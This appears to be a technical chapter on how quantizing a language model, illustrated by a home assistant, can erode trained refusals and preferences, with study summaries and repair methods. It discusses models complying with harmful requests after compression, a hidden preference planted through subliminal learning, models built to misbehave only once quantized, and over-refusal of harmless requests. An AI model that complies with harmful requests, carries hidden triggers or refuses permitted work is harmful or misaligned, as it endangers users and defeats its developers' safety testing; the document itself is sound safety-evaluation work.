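For dangerous actions, the developer would want to see no failures. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that is 4.9%, so 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the minimum number of trials for this. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A household that makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean 73 failures.

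The bound applies only to inputs like those tested, so a test of typed commands gives no bound for commands a child shouts over the television. Kaur also requires that the test inputs represent those in actual use and that success carries over to prompts outside the test. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests do not count as 300 independent trials.

Requiring no flips at all would be too strict for ordinary questions. At the 1.3% flip rate that Kübler and colleagues measured on reruns, an unchanged model would have only about a 2% chance of answering 300 questions without a flip.

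### Counting the variants

A developer might support three releases of the assistant's model, eight number formats, four runtimes (the programs that run the model) and five placements, such as the hub alone or the hub with a remote server. That makes 3 × 8 × 4 × 5 = 480 variants, and testing each one 300 times would take 144,000 runs. Even then, if every variant had a failure rate of 1%, about 24 of the 480 would pass by completing their 300 trials without a failure.

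Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline would require testing only 17 variants, but it could miss faults that arise from a particular combination. Kübler and colleagues found such a fault when a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 39 percentage points of accuracy in the runtime vLLM, apparently because of a bug, but far less in a spot check with another runtime. Supporting fewer combinations is a safer way to save work. For example, one release in two formats, with one runtime and three placements, has six variants and requires 1,800 runs.

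Developers can also concentrate on inputs whose results change easily. Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half of a 12,032-question test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit version caused. Such a test detects changes with fewer questions, but its flip rate will be higher than in ordinary use.

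### When the reference model is wrong

Consistency also preserves mistakes. A perfectly consistent copy of Llama 3.1 8B would repeat all 22 of its wrong executions in the car test by Afroze and colleagues. A variant that asked for confirmation in those cases would be less consistent but safer.

A flawed model can still be worth copying faithfully, because the developer knows the faults that testing revealed and can build checks around them, for instance by blocking unlock commands from unrecognised voices. A variant that happens to do better on the tested inputs has changed in ways nobody chose, and it may do worse on other inputs. It is better to correct the reference model, compress it again and judge both versions against the policy and each other. A change from acceptable to unacceptable conduct should block the release, and a change in the other direction deserves a closer look.

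How closely a variant of a home assistant's model must match the reference model depends on the task. Small talk can vary freely within the policy. For routine heating commands, similar error rates may be enough if other software keeps the temperature within safe limits. For locks and alarms, the variant should make the same decision as the reference model in every tested situation where the reference model is right, and follow the policy where the reference model is wrong. Probabilities help identify lock and alarm decisions that could easily change. If the reference model prefers "ask" to "unlock" by only 0.51 to 0.49, a small rounding error could make the variant choose "unlock" instead.

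## How quantization changes trained behaviour

Quantizing the home assistant's model changes almost every weight slightly. Whether the model still refuses a stranger depends on how close the decision was before quantization and on whether the resulting errors happen to make refusal more or less likely.

### Rounding weights to a grid

A 4-bit number can take 16 values. To store a group of weights in 4 bits, software picks a scale *s*, which is the distance between neighbouring points on a grid. It may also pick a zero point *z*, the stored integer that stands for a weight of zero. For each weight *w*, it stores the integer

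*q* = round(*w* / *s*) + *z*,

limited to the 16 available values. When the model runs, the software recovers an approximate weight, *s*(*q* − *z*).

In the simplest schemes, *z* is 0 and the integers run from −8 to 7. If a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.53 and 0.98, a scale of 0.98 / 7 = 0.14 maps the largest weight to 7.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.14 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
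|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| −0.53 | −3.79 | −4 | −0.56 | −0.03 |
| 0.98 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.98 | 0 |

Rounding moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half the scale, here 0.07. This grid runs from −1.12 to 0.98, so it wastes several points on large negative values that the group does not contain. Using integers from 0 to 15 with a zero point of 5 and a scale of 0.10 gives a grid from −0.5 to 1.0. The largest possible error within that range is 0.05, although these three weights, which become 0.1, −0.5 and 1.0, happen to have slightly larger errors than on the previous grid.

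One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 4.2, the scale would have to be 0.6, and 0.12 would round to zero. Most formats therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

The effect of the rounding errors depends on which weights they fall on, as well as on their sizes, because a layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. With inputs of 1, −1 and 1, the original weights give 1.63 and the rounded ones give 1.68. If the same three errors fell on different weights, with 0 on the first, +0.02 on the second and −0.03 on the third, the result would be 1.58.

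### Five names on the download page

Downloadable quantized models are usually labelled with one of five names. GGUF is a file format that covers many rounding schemes, while the other four are methods for choosing the rounded values.

| Name | How it works | Needs sample text? |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF | File format of the program llama.cpp, with schemes from about 2 to 8 bits | Not for the basic schemes |
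| AWQ | Runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, and protects them | Yes |
| GPTQ | Rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error | Yes |
| HQQ | Fits the grid to the weights by solving an optimisation problem | No |
| NF4 | Uses 16 unevenly spaced grid points, suited to weights that follow a bell curve | No |

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) reports that some GGUF schemes use only a scale, while others add an offset. The newer "K" schemes arrange weights in blocks of 256 and give each block several scales. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that llama.cpp's formats compress only the weights. It also notes that llama.cpp's tools use techniques from GPTQ and AWQ, so the three names don't refer to fully separate methods.

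The sample text used to calibrate quantization is usually ordinary writing. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) followed the original AWQ procedure and used a small sample from the Pile, a general text collection. Such a sample identifies the weights that matter for ordinary text, which may not be the ones that matter for refusing a dangerous request.

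### How a small error reverses a decision

Suppose a stranger asks the assistant to open the door, and the first token of its answer will begin either a refusal or an unlock command. If the refusal token's score is 0.2 higher and no other token is likely, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·²), or 55%. If rounding errors from quantization then make its score 0.1 lower than the unlock token's, its probability falls to 47.5%.

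The assistant would refuse this request 7.5 percentage points less often with random sampling, and would go from always refusing it to never refusing it with greedy decoding. If the lead had been 4, the same shift would have lowered the probability of refusal from 98.2% to 97.6% and left the greedy output unchanged.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) measured such reversals in two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing left to right. Storing weights and activations at 4 bits changed 47% of the choices with a margin below 0.1 in one model and 51% in the other, about as often as a coin toss would.

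How often a model's top two options nearly tie depends on the test. For the option-choosing model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the leading option was less than one point ahead in 4% of items of a familiar kind and 59% of items from public test sets. The same compression changed more decisions in the public sets. A developer who tests only requests like those in the training data would probably underestimate how many decisions compression changes.

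Quantization can turn refusals into compliance and compliance into refusals, but the two changes need not cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with the other 10. In 20 of the refusals and 2 of the compliant cases, the model was almost equally likely to do the opposite. If quantization flips half of these near-ties in each group, the model loses ten refusals and gains one.

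### Refusals lost while quality held

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (June 2026) tested whether quality scores reveal such losses. The study covered six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Pairing each model with several formats gave 51 combinations, of which 6 were baselines and 45 were quantized further.

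Each row covers 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores included BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, and ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words. The safety prompts tested refusal, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), truthfulness and bias.

Kadadekar calls a row a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine rows met this definition. A tenth, Mistral 7B in a 2-bit GGUF format, missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

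| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Rejected after all tests | Largest change in refusal, as labelled by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1, plus the near case | 3 | 16.4 points |
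| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 points |

The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, where refusal fell by 68 points on the study's direct measure while BERTScore rose by 8.5 points. GPTQ also reduced refusal by 55 points in Phi-2 and 12 points in Mistral 7B. GGUF formats of 5 bits or more caused little change in any model.

The direction of each loss is more certain than its size. The largest change the judge model measured for any GPTQ version was 51 points, not 68, and on one Mistral row the refusal rate it measured differed by 65 points from a count based on fixed phrases. However, a second judge model's labels matched the first's on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and all ten rows stayed in their categories.

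A quality gain of 8.5 points is also hard to call stable. A developer who treated a BERTScore change of more than 2 points in either direction as a warning would have caught four of the nine hidden dangers, including the three with the largest refusal losses. The other five, with refusal losses of 12 to 23 points, would still have passed.

Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and used separate software for AWQ and GPTQ, so the differences between formats could partly reflect how those programs prepare prompts or run the model, rather than the rounding method alone. The results are a reason to distrust particular AWQ and GPTQ files, but they do not prove that those methods always do more harm than GGUF at 4 bits.

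### A warning sign in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that models that began to refuse less often also worded their remaining refusals less uniformly. A model that used to open most refusals with the same phrase began to use many different openings and to write longer refusals.

The study turns this into a screening index based on four measures: the share of answers with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the answers spread over those openings, and the average length of a refusal. The index rescales the size of each measure's change from the baseline to between 0 and 1, then adds the four numbers, giving more weight to measures that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

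Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ scored 0.43 on the index. The share of its most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its refusals became about 68 tokens longer. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous or near-dangerous rows for direct safety testing and labelled 23 of the 45 quantized rows low risk.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kadadekar chose the weights and the cutoff using the same 45 rows. Kadadekar also recalculated the weights 45 times, each time leaving out one row and then scoring it, and still caught all ten. But every round used the same measures and cutoff, and the omitted row was usually closely related to some of the other 44. Even ignoring those problems, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 72%. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten.

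The index also saves little work, because to calculate it a developer has to collect the model's answers to harmful requests, and could grade those answers directly instead.

### Other tests of lost refusals

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantization reduced refusals while usefulness held. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, Llama 2 7B complied with 29.8% of harmful requests before quantization and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ quantization. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates helpful conversation out of ten, fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

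The same study tested three quantization methods that include further training. With ten harmless training examples, 4-bit versions of Llama 2 7B complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original under ordinary sampling. Rounding may not be the main cause, since the extra training could weaken refusals by itself.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings on quantization after training as inconclusive and cites work in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

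In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 harmful requests. Its compliance rate rose from 14.7% to 19.0% under simple 4-bit rounding but fell to 11.0% under AWQ. These differences amount to 13 and 11 answers, so chance could explain them. Compliance with requests to deceive someone rose more clearly under simple 4-bit rounding, from 42.7% to 53.7%.

For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with harmful requests appeared to rise from 56.7% to 77.6% after 4-bit quantization. However, 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were highly repetitive, compared with 3% before. When asked for an insult, it repeated variations of the word "insinuating". A judge model that counts such answers as compliance will overstate the harm, although the 4-bit model is plainly no longer working well.

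### "Quality survived, so alignment survived"

A developer who tests a quantized model only for quality, and then ships it as safe, relies on an argument with two premises:

1. The quantized model scores about as well as the reference model on quality tests.
2. A quantized model that keeps its quality also keeps its refusals.

A quantized model can keep its quality and still lose refusals. Developers can check quality and will often find that it has held, but the nine hidden dangers are cases where quality held and safety fell. Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each of the six models, using 36 pairings of a quality measure and a safety measure. Every pairing correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in at least one other, so no single rule for inferring safety from quality would work for all six.

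In Kadadekar's data, whether stable quality makes a large loss of refusals unlikely depends heavily on the format. None of the 22 GGUF versions at 4 bits or more was a hidden danger, meaning a version that kept its quality but lost many refusals, but 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were. Even for GGUF, the evidence is thin. If the 22 versions were independent trials, a true failure rate of up to about 13% could still produce no failures, and they are not independent because they come from only six models.

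Although quantization rounds weights throughout a model, it can weaken refusals without much loss of general ability. A quality score averages over many tokens, most of which may be easy to predict, while a refusal can depend on one early token that was only slightly more likely than the alternative. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they compressed the key-value cache instead of the weights. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused.

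The same gap appears in trained caution about stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 questions that gave too little information to single out a person by age, religion or another trait, so the correct answer was always "unknown". They asked each question five times and selected those on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer. Under 1% of these drew at least one stereotyped answer at 8 bits, compared with 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits and 6% to 21% at 3 bits. Perplexity rose by 2.8% to 10.5% at 4 bits, and the model with the smallest rise had the most new stereotyped answers.

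Quantization can also make a model handle a task worse while barely changing its score on that task. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested models of 9 to 35 billion parameters as customer-service agents that call software tools. Quantizing Gemma 4 31B to 4 bits barely changed its success rate on telecom tasks, from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use.

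The score stayed flat because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually had time to recover. When the researchers recounted successes with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. However, invalid calls rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task. A home assistant still has less room for error than this test allowed, because a wrong call may succeed and open the door.

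Testing only the full-precision model is especially risky when the model comes from an untrusted source, because an attacker can build one that misbehaves only after quantization.

### Equal errors, opposite effects

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) examined whether the size of the rounding error predicts the change in behaviour. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas. Some copies learned the preference from text that mentioned pandas, and others learned it from number sequences written by a panda-preferring copy, an effect called subliminal learning. They trained control copies on number sequences from a copy without the preference.

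The researchers asked each model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and averaged the probability of "panda". They subtracted the controls' average and divided by the same difference at 16 bits:

*R* = (*P*ₘ − *P*꜀ at the tested precision) / (*P*ₘ − *P*꜀ at 16 bits),

where *P*ₘ is the trained model's average and *P*꜀ the controls'. An *R* of 1 means that the preference kept its strength. In one copy with the hidden preference, the panda probability was 53.1% at 16 bits and 60.9% under 4-bit HQQ, while the controls went from 17.3% to 16.9%. That gives *R* = 44.0 / 35.8 = 1.23.

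| Treatment | Hidden preference (*R*) | Explicit preference (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| HQQ, 8 bits | 1.03–1.10 | 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4 bits, output layer left at 16 bits | 1.23–1.30 | 0.99–1.02 |
| NF4, 4 bits, output layer left at 16 bits | 0.27–0.30 | 0.98–1.04 |
| HQQ, 4 bits, output layer included | 1.33–1.40 | 1.16–1.19 |
| Same 4-bit errors as in the row above, reversed in sign or shuffled | 0.22–1.58 | 0.64–1.02 |

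With the output layer left alone, the errors from HQQ and NF4 differed in size by only about 4%, yet HQQ strengthened the hidden preference and NF4 removed most of it. To test whether the arrangement of the errors mattered, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among the weights within each group of 64, as in the three-weight example above. One shuffle raised the hidden preference to more than 1.5 times its original strength, and another cut it to about a quarter.

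The explicit preference was steadier, though one shuffle still cut it to 0.64 in one of the two trained copies. It is unclear whether open training caused the steadiness. The explicit copies reached the required strength after 9 training steps, while the hidden copies trained for 342 and their weights changed more, which could explain their greater sensitivity. The experiment also covers only one model and one harmless preference.

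### What changes inside the model

One early explanation for the effects of compression looked for damage to a model's "refusal direction". To find it, researchers average a model's activations on harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

*r* = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests.

Adding the direction *r* to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Researchers compare two versions of a model by the cosine similarity of their *r* directions, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

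Chhabra and Khalili found that the refusal direction's similarity to the original was 0.99 or more after AWQ and 8-bit quantization, but as low as 0.34 after pruning. They concluded that quantized models stay safe because they keep this direction. However, they tested attacks after compression only on pruned models, so they did not check that conclusion against the quantized models' refusals.

Kadadekar's results contradict it. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals, and it did not distinguish dangerous versions from the rest. Masud and Shefa similarly found that at 4 bits, both quantizers kept more than 99% of the weight change from training, but the hidden preference swung in opposite directions under the two.

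A model could lose refusals despite a high similarity for several reasons. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a refusal signal that had shrunk by half would still score 1. The direction is an average over many requests, while a refusal depends on the score for one request. A similarity of 0.97 also means the two directions are 14 degrees apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several distinct refusal directions, so rounding might disturb one that the comparison does not cover.

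Xu and colleagues argue more specifically that refusal depends on a few weak dimensions of a model's activations, while perplexity reflects all dimensions. When a few large values set a shared scale, the grid can be too coarse for the weak signals, just as a weight of 4.2 made 0.12 round to zero. Giving every dimension its own scale in each model's most sensitive layer prevented 50% to 100% of the lost refusals. This is good evidence that the explanation holds for the key-value cache, but the experiment did not compress weights.

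In Kadadekar's models, the neurons that responded most strongly to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But the ratio was no higher in the dangerous versions, so it cannot explain why only some versions lost their refusals.

Jang and colleagues favour the explanation that rounding mostly reverses close decisions, where the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities. If so, quantization should make a model's existing mistakes more common without adding new kinds. Consistent with this, only 3 of the 1,646 invalid tool calls by the 4-bit Gemma model named a tool that the original model had never wrongly called. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no record of the token probabilities.

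Rath and Maliakkal instead describe the stereotyped answers in their test as new behaviour, because the original model had not given them in five attempts. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which suppresses less likely answers. If a model gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 30% and "unknown" 70%, five samples at that temperature would all be "unknown" about three times in four. Many of the apparently new biases could therefore have already been present in the original model, as stereotyped answers that were nearly as probable as "unknown".

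Near-ties alone cannot explain the largest losses. If errors were equally likely to favour refusal or compliance on each request, a refusal with any lead would flip less than half the time, and the refusal rate would be expected to fall by less than 50 points. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell by 68 points. More likely, the errors pushed many requests in the same direction, which is possible because every request passes through the same rounded weights. Masud and Shefa's shuffles show that the arrangement of errors can have this kind of systematic effect, at least on a hidden preference.

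### Why an explicit preference held and refusals did not

The explicit panda preference held up under quantization, but refusals did not, even though developers also train them explicitly, with examples of requests to decline. This suggests that explicit training alone does not make behaviour robust to quantization.

The choice of model may be part of the answer. Masud and Shefa used Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of Kadadekar's six models with no AWQ or GPTQ version classed as a hidden danger or as losing both quality and safety. It also gave the fewest new stereotyped answers in Rath and Maliakkal's test. But when Xu and colleagues stored its key-value cache at 4 bits, the model lost 90% of its refusals.

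The studies also used different 4-bit methods. Masud and Shefa did not test AWQ or GPTQ. In their test with shuffled errors, they found that some 4-bit errors can weaken even an explicit preference by a third.

They also measured an average probability, which can hide reversed decisions. If the controls' probability were zero, the fall from 55% to 47.5% in the door example would give an *R* of about 0.86, but it would be a lost refusal in a refusal rate measured under greedy decoding.

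Finally, naming a favourite animal is easier to preserve than refusing. The panda question has nearly the same form each time, and no other training conflicts strongly with the answer. Refusing conflicts with the model's training to be helpful, and the requests vary widely in wording and in how obviously harmful they are, so more of those decisions are probably close. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test refusals and an explicit preference on the same models with the same quantization methods, and record the lead behind each decision.

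## Quantizing a model while preserving its refusals

If a model has lost some of its refusals through quantization, the developer can switch to a less aggressive quantization format or try to repair the model. Of three recent repair methods, the contrastive alignment loss changes what the quantization method optimises, Q-resafe trains the model again after quantization, and Q-realign uses quantization to restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning removed.

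### Why ordinary quantization ignores conduct

Many quantization methods choose their settings by trying to keep each layer's output close to the original. If *X* holds a layer's inputs, *W* its weights and *Q* the rounding, they minimise the reconstruction error

‖*WX* − *Q*(*W*)*Q*(*X*)‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original outputs and the rounded ones.

This sum does not depend on what the model then does. In the door example, a small error was enough to turn a refusal into an unlock command. The same error in a heating command with a clear lead would not change the command, but it would add just as much to the sum.

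In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared quantization objectives on Llama 3.1 8B with weights and activations at 4 bits. They scored each quantized copy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can pick out the safe answer. The original model scored 62.6%. Minimising squared error gave the lowest reconstruction error of the objectives tested, but that copy scored 57.2%. Matching the original's output probabilities by KL divergence gave 58.0%.

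### Pushing the model away from its untuned self

The alternative that Wee and colleagues propose compares the quantized copy with two other models: the reference model, and the pre-trained model from which the developer made it. For each input, the method selects the 500 tokens to which the reference model gives the highest probability (set *A*) and the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two full-precision models (set *B*). It rescales the probabilities within each set to add up to 1 and minimises

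KL(*P*_reference ‖ *P*_copy) on *A* − α KL(*P*_pre-trained ‖ *P*_copy) on *B*,

with α at 0.75. The first term pulls the copy towards the reference model. The subtracted term pushes it away from the pre-trained model on the tokens where post-training made the most difference.

The method learns rotations and scalings *T* without retraining the weights. These cancel out at full precision, since (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*) = *WX*, but they change the numbers that GPTQ then rounds. The method needs 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. For Llama 2 7B it took 26 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method it builds on.

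On Llama 3.1 8B, the SafetyBench score rose from 57.5% with OSTQuant to 60.1%, which recovers about half of the loss. The gains were smaller on Llama 2 7B (from 48.9% to 49.7%, with the original at 50.0%) and on Qwen2 7B (from 66.5% to 66.8%, with the original at 69.4%). Even the gain on Llama 3.1 is probably overstated, because the researchers tried several values of α on the same benchmark and reported the best. With α at 0.5 the score was 58.1%, and at 1 it was 59.0%. A model can also recognise the safe answer in a multiple-choice question and still comply with a harmful request, but the researchers tested resistance to harmful requests on Qwen2 7B, and their method did better than the others.

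The loss can keep falling after the copy matches the reference model. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the reference model refuses with a probability of 0.9 and the pre-trained model with 0.2. The loss is −1.02 when the copy's refusal probability is 0.9 and −2.24 when it is 0.99, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. According to the paper's appendix, the loss is lowest when the copy matches the reference model exactly, provided α is 1 and the full vocabulary is used. This is false in the example above, where those settings give a loss of −1.36 at 0.9 and −3.04 at 0.99. In practice the overshoot may be small, because the rotations and scalings cancel out at full precision and so can change only the rounding errors.

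The method also assumes that post-training improved everything it changed. This was not true of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about offensive content, where the pre-trained model scored 69.4% and the reference model 56.8%. In that category, the method pushes the copy away from the better model.

### Training the quantized model on the original's answers

Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the study that measured lost refusals in Llama 2 7B, starts from a model that someone has already quantized. It works in four steps:

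1. The original and the quantized model each answer a set of prompts. The original's answer counts as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected.
2. The method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss for that weight, which estimates how much the weight matters to the answers. It marks the top 60% as safety-critical and repeats the scoring as training goes on.
3. It trains an adapter on the pairs with direct preference optimization, changing only the marked weights.
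4. It rounds the adapter's changes to the format of the quantized model and adds them to it.

After one pass through a set of harmless conversations, a 4-bit Llama 2 7B complied with 1.8% of harmful requests. This was close to the original model's 0.3% and far below the rates for the other quantization methods that involve training. The repaired Gemma 7B complied with 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for the original. Each repair of Llama 2 took 1.2 GPU hours.

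Most of the benefit seems to come from the preference pairs. Ordinary preference training on the same kind of data reduced compliance with harmful requests just as far, to 1.5% and 2.4% on two 4-bit versions of Llama 2, but took 9.6 and 3.8 hours. Choosing which weights to update saved time, though the choice was not very selective. Updating only the top 20% of weights left the model complying with 13.9% of harmful requests. Either refusals depend on a large share of the weights, or this score is a poor way to find the ones that matter.

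The earlier Q-resafe paper already answers most of the objections from Wee and colleagues, who say the method needs additional curated data, works only when weights alone are quantized, and depends on mixed precision, which gives up much of the saving. The two models generate the preference pairs, so nobody has to label them, and harmless conversations were enough for the main result. The repair also worked on a format that rounds activations to 8 bits along with the weights, where it cut compliance from 19.2% to 5.2%. The fourth step keeps the repaired weights in the original low-precision format.

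The objection about mixed precision does apply to the version of Q-resafe for AWQ, which skips the preference training, keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, and a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 9.8 GB. A plain 8-bit copy would need 7 GB. The mixed copy kept its refusals. Across six sampling settings, it complied with 18% to 31% of harmful requests, compared with 18% to 30% for the original Llama 2 and 30% to 42% for the 4-bit AWQ copy.

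Extra precision takes much less memory when a model's refusals depend on a few layers. Xu and colleagues look for these layers by compressing the key-value cache one layer at a time, as part of a diagnosis that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. In Qwen2.5 7B with a 4-bit cache, keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache only 7% larger. Protecting the first four layers preserved fewer refusals than protecting two. In Mistral 7B, where many layers contribute, using a separate scale for every 64 dimensions worked better, reducing the loss from 15.2% to 7.3%.

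### Restoring refusals lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general model on household commands may weaken its refusals, and quantization that reproduced the fine-tuned model exactly would preserve that damage. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to undo it.

The method first trains a linear classifier for each layer of the model, before fine-tuning, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations *h*. The classifier labels a request harmful when its score, *w*·*h* + *b*, is positive, and it was right more than 90% of the time in every layer. Fine-tuning moves the two groups of activations closer together, so the model becomes less likely to treat a harmful request differently from a harmless one.

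The method then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. It learns how to scale the activations and where to clip extreme weights, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful requests. For harmless requests it minimises the reconstruction error, as ordinary quantization does. For harmful ones it minimises

log(1 + e^−(*w*·*ĥ* + *b*)),

where *ĥ* is the quantized activation. This loss is 0.69 when the classifier's score is 0, 0.13 at a score of 2 and less than 0.01 at 5. It therefore rewards moving a harmful request to the correct side of the boundary, but gives little reward for moving it much further.

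In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, a tenth of which they replaced with harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful requests. Quantizing the model to 8 bits with Q-realign reduced this rate to 8.7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With the best competing method, which leaves a safety instruction out of the prompts during fine-tuning and adds it back when the model is in use, the rate was 15.0%. Q-realign also reduced the rate from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

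The results are weaker in the formats that phones use. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to 13.6% of requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 45.4%. With 4-bit weights and activations, the harmful answer rate fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concede that this low rate is meaningless, because the model had lost much of its ability to write coherent text. Calibrating on harmful requests alone damaged the model in the same way.

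### Restoring the reference model or going beyond it

| | Contrastive alignment loss | Q-resafe | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | During quantization | After quantization | During quantization, after fine-tuning |
| Data | 128 samples of ordinary text | Prompts, which can be harmless; the models write the answers | 50 harmless and 150 harmful requests, plus 1,000 requests for the classifiers |
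| Other models needed | Pre-trained and reference models | Reference model | Model before fine-tuning |
| Hardware and software | Must support 4-bit weights and activations | Same as for the quantized model; the AWQ version needs mixed precision | Must support 8-bit weights and activations, for the best results |
| Cost for a 7B model | 26 minutes on an A100 | 1.2 hours on A100s | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
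| Relation to the reference model | Scores stayed below it, but the loss rewards going past it | Refusals came close to it; conversation scores rose above it | Most refusals returned, but the method also moves harmful requests away from where the reference model put them |

The safety scores in the three papers are not comparable, because the researchers used different tests and damaged their models in different ways.

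A repair that overshoots the original model is a concern for developers who want consistent behaviour. Q-resafe's preference loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens, and it has no term that stops this when the probabilities match the original's. The repaired 4-bit Llama 2 scored 7.1 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original. The higher score is welcome, but it means that the training changed more than refusals.

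*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, a later paper, compares its own method of choosing which weights to protect with a reimplementation of Q-resafe's, without Q-resafe's preference training. The paper's method scores each weight by subtracting its importance for general text from its importance for safety. Both methods kept 20%, 40% or 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights at 16 bits. Q-resafe's selection led to fewer harmful answers on one test (3.4% to 4.0%, against 4.3% to 5.1%) and more on another (8.0% to 9.3%, against 6.7% to 7.3%).

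However, plain AWQ quantization did not increase harmful answers on either test. The original model gave harmful answers to 6.1% and 9.7% of the requests, and the plain AWQ copy to 6.0% and 9.0%. The comparison therefore shows which method makes a model more cautious than the original, but not which is better at restoring lost refusals.

### What a refusal score leaves out

All of these repairs assume that refusing known harmful requests can serve as a proxy for alignment in general. Refusals are a good place to start because the right response to a blatantly harmful request is usually clear, a program can grade thousands of answers, and a lost refusal can do real damage. But a repair that optimises for refusals can raise the refusal score without preserving the rest of the model's behaviour.

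The most obvious gap is that the score does not count needless refusals. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score, as would one that produced only gibberish. General quality tests would expose both, but they might miss a home assistant that had started to refuse "kill the lights". *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can also make a model too cautious, and pushing such a model further from compliance makes the problem worse. A developer should therefore also test the repaired model on harmless requests with alarming wording.

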